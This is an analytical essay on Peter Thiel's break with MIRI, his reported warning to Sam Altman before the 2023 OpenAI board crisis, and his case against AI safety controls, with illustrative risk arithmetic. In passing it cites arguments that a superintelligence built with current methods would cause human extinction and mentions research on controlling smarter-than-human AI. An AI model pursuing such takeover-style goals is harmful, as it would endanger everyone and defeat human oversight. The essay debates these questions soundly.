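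None of this criticized the institute or people worried about AI risk. If anything, Thiel was asking the government to restrict what an AI company could do, though for reasons of national rivalry. His public complaint that the institute had turned Luddite appears only in the 2022 talk, seven years after he says he noticed it. He could have held the opinion privately all that time. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post may also have made his memory of 2015 clearer.

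### "Death with Dignity" and the call for a halt

Yudkowsky had been losing hope before the post. In December 2020 Soares announced that the research program the institute had started in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A researcher whose work the institute funded has attributed much of the failure to the institute's choice of tools. In this view, the institute relied on logic and causal networks, mostly ignored the mathematical theory of learning, recruited people who shared its assumptions, and then concluded from its lack of progress that the problem was nearly impossible. If so, some of its pessimism came from the approach it had taken since 2013 and not from the problem itself.

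The post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy," appeared on LessWrong on April 1, 2022. Thiel read aloud the post's actual summary, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel then compared this to handing out Kool-Aid, a reference to the Peoples Temple, the sect whose members died in a mass murder and suicide in Guyana in 1978.

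The comparison misses what Yudkowsky meant by dignity. He measured it by humanity's odds of survival, on a logarithmic scale. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, then

dignity = log₂(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Raising *p* from 1 to 2 percent roughly doubles the odds and adds about one unit. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 percent also adds about one unit, although the absolute change is tiny. So people gain dignity only by making survival more likely, and they can gain it even when success is very improbable. Yudkowsky also warned readers against desperate or unethical schemes. He was telling them to keep working without believing that they would probably win.

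The post's April Fools' Day date caused some confusion. At the end, Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking whether it is a joke, answers that of course it is, and then makes it fairly clear that he means what he has written. In June he published a long list of reasons for expecting disaster, so Thiel was right to take his despair seriously.

However, Yudkowsky's call for governments to stop AI came after both of Thiel's talks. On March 29, 2023, two months after the Oxford speech, *Time* published his essay "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down." An open letter had just asked laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), with a limit on computing power that would apply to governments and armies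 too. He argued that countries should enforce the ban even if that meant bombing a data center used to violate it. In an interview recorded the next day, he said he had thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but his friends kept telling him people outside the technology industry might be more receptive.

Yudkowsky is a Luddite by Thiel's definition, since he wants to stop a technology, but his Luddism is narrow. He wants to stop machines smarter than people because he thinks nobody can yet make them safe. In the essay, he made an exception for AI trained only on biology, as long as it did not start to talk or plan, and his argument gives no reason to oppose rockets or nuclear power.

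During 2023 the institute followed Yudkowsky and shifted its priorities toward policy and public communication, though it continued some technical research. It announced the change in January 2024 and now advocated an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. The institute's main proposal was now the plan that Yudkowsky had called unworkable in 2008. He had come to think that the alternative, one careful group solving the problem in time, was even less likely to succeed.

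### Why the money stopped

The institute's donor lists show that Thiel stopped giving, but not why. Yudkowsky and his colleagues have explained their own change of course at length, citing failed research and shrinking time, and their explanations do not depend on Thiel. New Savanna raises the question of whether the shift was a failure of nerve. The institute's staff would presumably answer that they had tried for years to solve the problem and reported what they found.

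This leaves Thiel's account as the main evidence about his motives, but the known dates suggest he stopped giving before he noticed the institute had turned pessimistic. His last gift with a known date arrived by February 2014. He says he noticed the change around 2015, when he had "reconnected" with people, which suggests he had already been out of touch. The introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a LessWrong transcript of a later interview, likewise says he had not been very active around the rationalists for about a decade. An undated gift in 2014 or 2015 could shorten the gap between his last donation and his noticing the change.

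Thiel kept some ties to the circles around the institute. In 2014 he returned to the Effective Altruism Summit as its keynote speaker, and Geoff Anders, the founder of Leverage Research, has said that Thiel was still a major donor to that organization in 2021 or 2022. Leverage had stopped describing itself as part of effective altruism by 2019, and its main subject was never AI. Since Thiel kept funding unusual research by people from the same circles, he probably did not stop funding the institute out of a general distaste for them. Given the dates, his disappointment with the institute's pessimism in 2015 better explains why he did not resume giving than why he stopped.

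## The reported warning to Sam Altman in November 2023

Years after his last known gift to the institute, Thiel reportedly told Altman that half of OpenAI's staff had come to believe Yudkowsky's ideas. Less than a week later, on November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, which can make the warning look like a correct prediction. Whether it was depends on what OpenAI's employees believed and, separately, on why four directors voted to remove him.

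### The dinner in Los Angeles

Keach Hagey, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, described the conversation in the opening scene of her biography of Altman and in an excerpt that the newspaper published in March 2025. Altman sat next to Thiel at a birthday party Thiel was giving for his husband at a Los Angeles restaurant. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* quotes the excerpt, in which Thiel said Altman didn't understand how Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff." The "stuff" was the fear that AI would kill everyone, which Yudkowsky had presented to a mass audience in his March 2023 *Time* essay.

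Altman dismissed the warning by pointing to Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had often spoken about AI risk and left in 2018. He seems to have meant that the company had already parted with its best-known alarmist and done well since.

The published versions of the warning differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who writes a newsletter on AI and once ran MetaMed, the medical research company that Thiel backed, worked from the full excerpt in *OpenAI #12*. He reports two more phrases, that "the EAs" had "taken over" OpenAI and that the safety people would "destroy" it. He shortens the main quotation to half the company believing "this stuff," and a reader pointed out that he had twice written "country" for "company." *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, a chapter-by-chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, gives only the gist, that apocalyptic thinking about AI had seeped too deeply into the company.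 In *Peter Thiel on Sam Altman*, an unsigned web summary and a poor source, Thiel urges Altman to purge effective altruists from the staff, which goes well beyond the words Hagey quotes.

In the fuller versions of the warning, Thiel blames Yudkowsky in one sentence and effective altruists in another, as if they were one movement. But many effective altruists at the time thought Yudkowsky was far too pessimistic.

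### Thiel's ties to Altman and OpenAI

Altman's first company, Loopt, made a location-sharing app. It joined the first group of startups at Y Combinator, a program that gives new companies money and advice in exchange for shares. Fortune (2023) reported that he sold Loopt in 2012 for about $43 million, made $5 million from the sale, and used that money to start a venture fund, Hydrazine Capital, with Thiel's backing. Hydrazine put most of its money into Y Combinator companies. Altman became president of Y Combinator in 2014, and Thiel joined as a part-time partner the following year.

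*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), another article connected with Hagey's book, traces Altman's interest in funding "hard tech," including AI, partly to Thiel's stagnation thesis. Thiel claims that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. The article also describes conversations between the two men about DeepMind's progress as part of the background to OpenAI.

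Altman and Musk discussed plans for OpenAI at a dinner in Silicon Valley in 2015. Fortune (2023) names Thiel among Musk's former PayPal colleagues who became involved. OpenAI announced its launch that December with $1 billion in combined pledges, but did not say how much Thiel had pledged. His firm Founders Fund reportedly bought OpenAI shares in the spring of 2023.

At the time of the dinner, Thiel was Altman's old friend and mentor, and he probably also had money in the company. He had good reasons, independent of any theory about Yudkowsky, to want Altman to keep control of it.

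### How good the evidence is

Hagey's account of this private conversation is carefully reported. Her book draws on more than 250 interviews, according to the publisher's description reprinted in OPEX Society's *The Optimist*. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the excerpt draws on dozens of conversations with insiders. Altman sat for interviews although he disliked the idea of a biography. Thiel also talked to her, and Kirkus Reviews quotes him telling her, of Altman, "We should treat him as more of a messiah figure."

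So either man, or another guest, could have told her about the dinner. The scene conveys Altman's impatience, which suggests that he or someone he confided in was a source, but this is only a guess.

None of the three people involved appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed the exchange. Zvi thinks the warning was false and paranoid, but he doesn't doubt that Thiel gave it and finds it likely that Thiel believed it. Since he is so hostile to the claim, he would probably have challenged the quotation if he had doubted it. Thiel and Altman stayed friends, and the NZ Herald reported that Altman was on the guest list for a party at Thiel's Washington house just before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Friends have little reason to quarrel in public over a dinner conversation, so their silence is weak evidence that the account is accurate.

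Hindsight is a bigger problem, because whoever described the dinner to Hagey almost certainly did so after the firing, which made a warning about enemies inside the company more worth telling. People also tend to remember warnings that seem to have come true, and the exact wording may have changed.

Hagey writes that Thiel had given Altman the same warning at earlier dinners. If so, he did not just reinterpret a vague remark after the fact. But the public accounts give no dates for the earlier warnings, and no message or email from the time has become public. Repetition also makes the timing less impressive, because a warning given often is more likely to come just before a crisis by chance.

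### Half the company

Whether Thiel was right about the staff depends on what "that stuff" means. If it means that AI could cause human extinction, his estimate of half may be too low, and the believers included Altman. In May 2023 Altman signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In February 2023 he had credited Yudkowsky on Twitter with getting many people interested in AGI and with being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The same worry led to the company's charter and nonprofit board and, according to Pedro Doria's wiki, helped OpenAI recruit people who saw it as more than an ordinary startup.

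If the claim refers to Yudkowsky's own conclusion, that everyone must stop building such systems, it is hard to reconcile with the work of OpenAI's staff, who trained the models he wanted governments to ban. Some may have agreed with him about the danger and stayed because they hoped to reduce it from inside, but it is hard to believe that half the company did.

OpenAI did have a LessWrong reading group, but people also join reading groups out of curiosity or to argue, so we can't infer from its existence how many members were persuaded. Not everyone at OpenAI who feared AI learned that fear from Yudkowsky. By saying "programmed", Thiel assumes that they all did, and that they hadn't thought it through for themselves.

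The departures are better evidence, because the people who left gave something up. According to The Decoder, seven employees left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2021 to found the rival laboratory Anthropic. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its "superalignment" team, also left. The team worked on how to control AI more intelligent than people, and Leike complained afterward that it had to fight for computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his equity to avoid being bound by OpenAI's exit agreement. Altman later said he was embarrassed that the company had threatened in its documents to take back people's shares.

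People who give up valuable shares over a belief usually hold it strongly, but the group was small. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people had worked on the long-term dangers of AGI at OpenAI and that about 16 remained. Thirty is roughly 4 percent of the 770 or so people OpenAI employed in November 2023. Other teams must have included sympathizers, but half the company would be about 385 people, nearly 13 times the size of that group.

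The staff also had an unplanned chance to take sides. Within days of the firing, more than 700 of the 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. At most about 70 people did not sign. Suppose Thiel was right and 385 employees held the beliefs he was worried about. Even if every person who didn't sign was one of them, then

believers who signed = at least 385 − 70 = 315

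If there were as many believers as Thiel said, more than four-fifths of them would have signed in support of Altman. So either there were far fewer, or most of them didn't want to do what Thiel feared.

The letter is poor evidence of what employees believed. Colleagues could see who had signed, Microsoft had offered jobs, and the firing endangered a planned sale that would have let employees cash in shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Some people surely signed for the money or because everyone else had. But Thiel was predicting what employees would do, and the ones he described as programmed did the opposite. Even Sutskever, a founder who worked among the staff, overestimated how many were on his side. He had voted to fire Altman and expected them to welcome it, according to The Decoder.

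### The four directors

Thiel's suspicion fits the board better than it fits the staff. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky took a seat on the board. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, the year he left. Three days after the firing, Roberts (2023) reported in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* that at least two directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. The connection was open, and Altman had accepted both the money and the directors.

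The board had six members in November 2023, and four of them voted against Altman: Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner and McCauley could not have fired him without the other two, who also needed their votes. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, but that doesn't make him an effective altruist. Nobody has shown that Sutskever was one either, though he was plainly afraid of AI. Roberts repeats a report in *The Atlantic* that Sutskever once commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI with the wrong goals and set it on fire.

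The board's balance had also shifted by accident. Zvi points out that it once had nine members and Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. If OpenAI had filled those seats with people loyal to him, the same four directors would have been a minority.

The only reason the directors gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. In their statement, which *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023) reproduces from the company's announcement, they appealed to OpenAI's mission and did not mention a dispute over safety. Because the directors said so little, others offered their own explanations. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, publicly wondered about an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down). Chris Lehane, one of Altman's advisers, insisted that effective altruists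 were behind the firing.

Hagey later reported that two people inside OpenAI, Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati, had spent months collecting evidence about how Altman managed. Sutskever put together dozens of examples of what he considered lies and other bad behavior, many with screenshots from Murati's work messages. In sworn testimony in October 2025, he said that most of the screenshots had come from Murati and that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Neither Sutskever nor Murati had known ties to effective altruism. Murati had complained that Altman let her subordinate, Greg Brockman, go around her. When she raised such problems with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she agreed not to take the problems to the board.

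Zvi's summary of Hagey's excerpt lists the other complaints. Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had not told the directors. He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had not said that. He also claimed that the company's joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He told Murati that the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip a safety review, which the company's top lawyer denied.

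Zvi goes a little too far in concluding that the firing was about ordinary misconduct by a chief executive and had nothing to do with AI safety. Two of these complaints are about false statements on safety reviews, and a reader of his newsletter objected on roughly these grounds. The directors' job was to make sure that OpenAI served humanity, and they could not do it if its chief executive misled them about which products had passed review. The summary of Hagey's interview on the podcast Keen On America says the firing involved tension between the safety-minded and commercial camps, as well as the board's belief that it had found "a pattern of deliberate deception." The Decoder takes Hagey's findings as support for the view that safety was central.

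A director who fires someone for misleading her about a safety review isn't necessarily trying to stop AI. Directors unconcerned about extinction could have objected to everything on the list. Seetharaman (2023), in *Altman's knack for dodging bullets*, reported that Altman had lost the confidence of senior people at Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI, the three organizations he had run. There is no sign that effective altruists were behind what happened at Loopt or Y Combinator. Andrew Marantz, who spent 18 months investigating Altman for the *New Yorker* with Ronan Farrow, says in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* that no single cause explains the firing.

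OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. According to the company's summary, the board fired him because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. That contradicts Thiel's theory, but the firm produced no written report, and people close to the inquiry have alleged that its design limited what it would reveal, which makes the inquiry weaker evidence.

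Fear of effective altruists may have helped cause the crisis. Toner's article, published that October, had compared OpenAI's caution unfavorably with Anthropic's, and Altman then tried to remove her. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that shortly before the firing, Sutskever saw senior colleagues write in a chat channel that effective altruism was the real problem and that OpenAI needed to cut its links to it. Zvi suspects that stories like Thiel's encouraged Altman to push Toner out, and to deceive Sutskever in the attempt. The dinner came too late to have prompted Altman's effort. Earlier warnings could have contributed, but nothing published connects them to what he did.

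Thiel's word "destroy" has some support. In their letter, OpenAI's employees said the directors had told the company's leaders that letting it be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission." Directors who answered to a charter rather than to shareholders could think this way, as an investor would fear. But the directors gave in, and within five days Altman was back. Toner and McCauley left the board. Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter, which asked for Altman's return.

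Thiel was right that people with ties to effective altruism had enough power at OpenAI to help remove its chief executive, and that Altman was too relaxed about the danger to himself. He was wrong about the staff, who forced the board to take Altman back. His account also leaves out the two executives who gathered the evidence against Altman. Their complaints about his honesty would have been serious even at a company where Yudkowsky had no influence.

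## Thiel's case against AI safety

Thiel explained why he thinks slowing AI would be wrong in long interviews with the economist Tyler Cowen in February 2024, the comedian and podcaster Joe Rogan that August, Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution (a conservative research center at Stanford) that October, and the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. He had not given his reasons in his speeches of 2022 and 2023, which were about people who had lost their nerve, or in his reported warning to Altman, which was about who had influenced OpenAI's staff. Fortune (2026) counts the Douthat interview among his most extensive public remarks on the subject. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that he also developed the argument in private lectures and in essays for the religious journal *First Things*.

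Thiel argues that societies need economic growth to stay peaceful and that AI is almost the only source of it left. He expects people who fear AI to want it stopped everywhere, which he believes only a world government could do. He thinks such a government would probably become a tyranny that nobody could escape or overthrow.

### Stagnation and rivalry

Thiel's argument starts from his stagnation thesis. In the first part of his Hoover Institution interview, he contrasts rapid progress in the "world of bits" with much slower progress in the world of atoms. In the 1960s, people expected flying cars, supersonic travel everywhere and cures for many diseases. He prefers to measure the slowdown in economic terms, and says the average millennial is having a harder time than their parents did at the same age.

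He also does a calculation about science. He guesses that there are 100 times as many people with PhDs as in 1924. Even if science as a whole still advances as fast as it did then,

output per PhD now ÷ output per PhD in 1924 = 1 ÷ 100 = 1%

which is a fall of 99 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it shows that scientists have become less capable only if discoveries are as easy to make as they used to be. If people made the easy ones first, as Cowen has argued, output per scientist would fall anyway. Thiel allows that this may be true, though he suspects baby boomers of using it as an excuse.

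Thiel thinks the slowdown has many causes, including regulation and bad schools, but he now emphasizes fear. In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, the partial transcript of the Rogan interview, he applies this explanation to nuclear power. He believes the turning point came in the mid-1970s, when India built a bomb after receiving American reactor technology. Governments could then have allowed reactors in some countries but not others, which is hard to justify, or created a world authority to police them all. Instead they regulated nuclear power so heavily that new plants became too expensive. A reader commenting on the transcript objected that the greater danger comes from enriching uranium, and that a country can run reactors without doing this itself.

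To explain why stagnation is dangerous, Thiel draws on René Girard, a French literary scholar who taught at Stanford and became his friend. Girard thought that people want things largely because other people want them. Two people who imitate each other therefore come to want the same things and become rivals, and the more alike they are, the worse the conflict. Ancient societies, in his account, ended these conflicts by uniting against a single victim, whom they blamed for everything. This works only while people believe the victim is guilty. The Bible undermined that belief by taking the victim's side, as in the story of Cain and Abel, so blaming a victim no longer works well as a way to restore peace. Girard read biblical prophecies of the end of the world as predictions of what people would do to each other with ever more powerful weapons.

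Growth helps because rivals can both become richer. In the second part of his Hoover Institution interview, Thiel predicts that a society without growth would become "zero sum" and nasty, and would drift toward autocracy because "the pie won't grow."

The connection between Girard's theory and growth is weaker than Thiel suggests. If people want something because a rival has it, giving everybody more won't end the rivalry, and some things people fight over, such as rank, can't be increased for everyone. Growth may make peace easier, but it doesn't guarantee it. Thiel himself tells Robinson about Norman Angell, whose 1910 bestseller argued that a war between Britain and Germany would make no economic sense. The war began four years later, between countries that had been growing for decades.

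The next premise is that AI is the only important field still advancing. Thiel told Douthat that without it there would be nothing going on. In his view, computers escaped the slowdown because what happened on the internet mostly didn't affect the physical world, so governments regulated it lightly. AI can act on the physical world, for example by flying a drone, and he expects regulators to treat it more like a medicine than a video game. On this argument, slowing AI would stop the last source of growth.

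### Fear as the route to world government

Thiel uses "Antichrist" to mean a ruler or system that gains world power by promising safety from catastrophe. He told Robinson it could be a recurring historical type, such as Nero or Napoleon, or an ideology such as communism, or one final dictator.

He admires two early 20th-century novels about such a dictator, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. He says both have the same plot hole, in which the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember and people give him control of the world for no apparent reason. Thiel thinks a novelist writing after 1945 could easily supply the reason, because people now have weapons that might kill everyone. The Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it.

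Thiel calls "peace and safety," a phrase from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, the slogan of the Antichrist. He sees nothing wrong with peace or safety in themselves, but he argues that when the alternative is the destruction of everything, people will give up far more for them than they would have in 1750.

Thiel compares this with *One World or None*, a short 1946 film about the atomic bomb. Its title offers a choice between world government and destruction, and since nobody wants destruction, there is only one option. Thiel thinks "Antichrist or Armageddon" describes the same choice better, because both sound terrible and people will look for a third way. This is a good point about framing decisions, and it doesn't require belief in prophecy.

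Thiel fears a world state because nobody could move away from it and no rival country could show that another system worked better. He asks what tax rates would be in such a world, which he compares to East Germany. He says a world state would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop AI.

Thiel tells Robinson that people should worry about both dangers but far more about the Antichrist, because hardly anyone does. Newspapers discuss nuclear war and climate change every day, while anyone who brings up the Antichrist sounds outlandish. Neglect is a reason to study a danger more, but it is little evidence of how likely or large the danger is.

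Joe Lonsdale, a friend of Thiel's who co-founded Palantir with him, treats a remark Thiel made to Douthat as the key to the whole theory. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes Thiel as saying that the "default political solution" to existential risks is "one-world governance." This is an empirical claim that readers can check against what people have proposed.

### The katechon

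"Katechon," Greek for "that which restrains," is a New Testament word for the force that holds back the Antichrist. Paul uses it in 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7 without saying what the force is, and the church has never defined it. John Henry Newman, the 19th-century English cardinal, identified it with the existing framework of society and government. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, thought different powers had filled the role at different times.

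In his February 2024 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Thiel gives anti-communism as his main modern example. From 1949 to 1989 it stopped one ideology from taking over the world. It was violent and often hard to justify morally, but it united people who otherwise had little in common.

Thiel also argues that a restraining force can turn into what it restrains. He says the anti-communists could have stopped once communism collapsed, but they started trying to run the world themselves. He told Robinson that the United States is a natural candidate for both roles because it leads globalization and the resistance to it.

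This makes the katechon a poor guide to who is on which side. A campaigner against AI could claim to be restraining a dangerous power, and Thiel grants that the climate activist Greta Thunberg sees herself in a similar way. He could reply that the Antichrist would make the same claim, but that suspicion would also apply to anyone who claims to be protecting the world from the Antichrist, including an investor like Thiel. He seems aware of this, and told Cowen that he "wouldn't put too much weight" on the concept.

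### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel's main example of someone proposing world government is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Bostrom published in 2019 while at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

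Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear bomb that anyone could have made from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed glass and metal from the world, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because physicists elsewhere would have rediscovered it. A few people would have used the bomb even if they died doing so. A real bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

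He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, nothing can reliably make countries cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization if they could. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

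Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, very effective policing, and strong global governance. The Next Web (2019), like Thiel, treated the list as a plan for a surveillance state and a world government, and made fun of it.

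Thiel incorrectly told Cowen that the paper was about how to stop AI risks and that its ideas included changing the culture so that nobody would have "heterodox ideas anymore." The paper is about dangerous technology in general, and much of it concerns weapons and biology. Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much, because if a technology lets one person destroy a city, reducing the number of people who want to do so has little effect unless that number falls almost to zero.

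He estimates that halving their number might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. An illustration shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and that the number needed to devastate civilization is somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 5,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed is above 5,000, and

probability that it is above 5,000 = log₁₀(10,000 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.075

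or about 7.5 percent.

Thiel's claim about policing is better supported. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would take less than 1 percent of world output if its cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He presents it as an example of what full protection against the worst technologies might require, and it is as frightening as Thiel says.

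Bostrom's support for such measures is conditional. In his conclusion, which *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces, he finds a *pro tanto* reason (one that other considerations may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance and policing. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks in the main discussion, but warns readers not to infer that they are small. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an EA Forum post critical of Bostrom, notes that he later returns to the drawbacks and ties the strength of his case to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also proposes narrower measures that don't need a world government, such as background checks in some laboratories, and slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.

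Bostrom's complete solution comes close to a world government in matters of security. It would include some way to make countries cooperate even when they have strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it. A body that could force the United States and China to cooperate would have some of the powers of a state, even if it had no control over taxes, schools or courts. So Thiel is roughly right about where the solution leads, but he leaves out Bostrom's conditions and the less drastic options.

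People can also reject Bostrom's hypothesis without Thiel's appeal to the Antichrist. Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger, takes a position close to Thiel's on other grounds. According to a summary of his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and worries about relying too much on governance.

### Control of computing power

Thiel told Rogan that the RAND Corporation, a California research organization, was promoting "Global Compute Governance." "Compute" means computing power, and the idea is to control AI through its hardware. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centers that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments can therefore count chips and inspect data centers much more easily than they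 can watch programmers.

"Compute governance" covers measures of very different strength. A government could ask companies to report large training runs, require a license for them, or refuse to export chips to a rival, all without a new authority above countries. Yudkowsky proposed a much stronger measure in 2023, a worldwide ban, and the institute later called for an international halt. Even Yudkowsky's plan relies on states to make and enforce a treaty. They would keep their own governments but give up the freedom to develop one technology.

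Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Bostrom notes that only nine countries have them, and credits this partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. This required inspections, threats and occasional force, but no world government. The precedent is uncomfortable because the main treaty let five countries keep their bombs, which is the kind of double standard Thiel considers hard to justify.

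The keystroke problem depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. If it needs a huge data center, inspectors can ignore everyone without one. If better methods let someone build it with a few hundred chips, limits must become stricter and inspections more intrusive, and Thiel's description could eventually come true. People who favor a halt need to explain how they would stop progress in methods as well as hardware. It would also help them if large countries had their own reasons for caution. Rogan assumed that China would race ahead, but Thiel suggested that the Communist Party might slow AI on its own because it could lose control of the technology.

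### What Thiel concedes

Thiel concedes a good deal to the other side, despite his talk of the Antichrist. He told Cowen that fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously." He told Robinson that there was "some truth" in all the fears about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, the environment and AI, and suggested putting the people who hold them in a room to argue about which matter most. He wanted to add totalitarian world government to those fears, as a danger of about the same size.

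He also distrusts the AI companies. He told Rogan he found it far more plausible that a company would promise to be ethical and then cut corners than that it would keep its promises. He said that if Silicon Valley's best story ends with people going to the glue factory like old horses, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too."

Thiel told both Rogan and Robinson that effective altruists were winning the argument about AI. He may have meant that they were right or only that they were persuading people. With Rogan he mostly talked about the public mood, and predicted that governments would regulate or outlaw AI. With Robinson he said their case was about dangerous "corner cases" in a technology nobody fully understands. He dismissed the idea of a godlike AI as "transhumanist nonsense," but took seriously an arms race in drones that choose their own targets. He seems to have accepted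 the modest version of their case and rejected the extreme one.

Thiel conceded to Joe Rogan that technological stagnation "had this partially protective thing," although he believes it has badly damaged society. He said that if hypersonic weapons and small nuclear reactors had kept advancing for 50 years, the world might have blown up by now. On this account, people who feared a technology slowed it down without creating a world state, and may have saved civilization by doing so. The policy Thiel opposes may therefore have worked in his own best historical example, though he could still argue that AI is different.

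### The Antichrist and effective altruists

Thiel told Robinson that the Antichrist probably "presents as a great humanitarian," as a great philanthropist and as an effective altruist. People often take this to mean that effective altruists are the Antichrist, and the argument would go like this:

1. The Antichrist would slow AI in the name of peace and safety.
2. Effective altruists want to slow AI in the name of peace and safety.
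3. Therefore effective altruists are the Antichrist.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. Arsonists and cooks both carry matches, but that doesn't make cooks arsonists. The argument would need the stronger premise that *only* the Antichrist would slow AI in the name of peace and safety. That is false on Thiel's own account, since he thinks China's rulers might slow it to keep their power, and ordinary people might support this because they fear for their jobs or lives. The second premise is also too broad, because many effective altruists don't work on AI and some of those who do are helping to build it.

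A weaker version of Thiel's argument holds up. Would-be tyrants often exaggerate a danger and then ask for the power to deal with it, so people should be suspicious when someone does both at once. But honest people also warn of real dangers and ask for the power to deal with them. Talk of safety does little to distinguish the two, so one has to look at whether the danger is real, how much power they are asking for, who would hold it, and whether anyone could take it back.

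### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Thiel's argument, without the religious language, compares the risk that AI causes a catastrophe with the risk that attempts to prevent one create a lasting tyranny. He told Robinson that such risks are hard to measure because we have only one world. The numbers below are therefore illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose that without international controls there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 2 percent chance of lasting tyranny. Strict controls remove 60 percent of the AI risk, leaving 4 percent, but raise the chance of tyranny to 5 percent. Suppose too that tyranny is exactly as bad as catastrophe and that both can't happen together. Then

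chance of a terrible outcome without controls = 10% + 2% = 12%

chance of a terrible outcome with controls = 4% + 5% = 9%

and the controls are worth having. In general, they come out ahead when

*e* × *a* > *k* × *d*

where *a* is the chance of an AI catastrophe without controls, *e* is the share of it that controls remove, *d* is how much they add to the chance of tyranny, and *k* is how bad tyranny is compared with catastrophe. In the example, the left side is 6 percentage points and the right side is 3. The table shows how far each number has to move, with the others held fixed, before the verdict flips.

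| Quantity | Illustrative value | Controls lose if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe without controls (*a*) | 10% | below 5% |
| Share of that risk that controls remove (*e*) | 60% | below 30% |
| Added chance of lasting tyranny (*d*) | 3 points | above 6 points |
| Badness of tyranny relative to catastrophe (*k*) | 1 | above 2 |

Thiel and Yudkowsky could agree about the risk of tyranny and still reach opposite conclusions about controlling AI. If the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent, as a strong pessimist might say, the same controls reduce it by 54 percentage points and are worth having unless they push the chance of tyranny above 56 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, the controls reduce it by 1.2 points but add 3 points to the chance of tyranny, so they do more harm than good. Thiel's opposition therefore depends heavily on his belief that AI is less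 powerful than Yudkowsky thinks, and his argument about the Antichrist has no bearing on whether that belief is correct.

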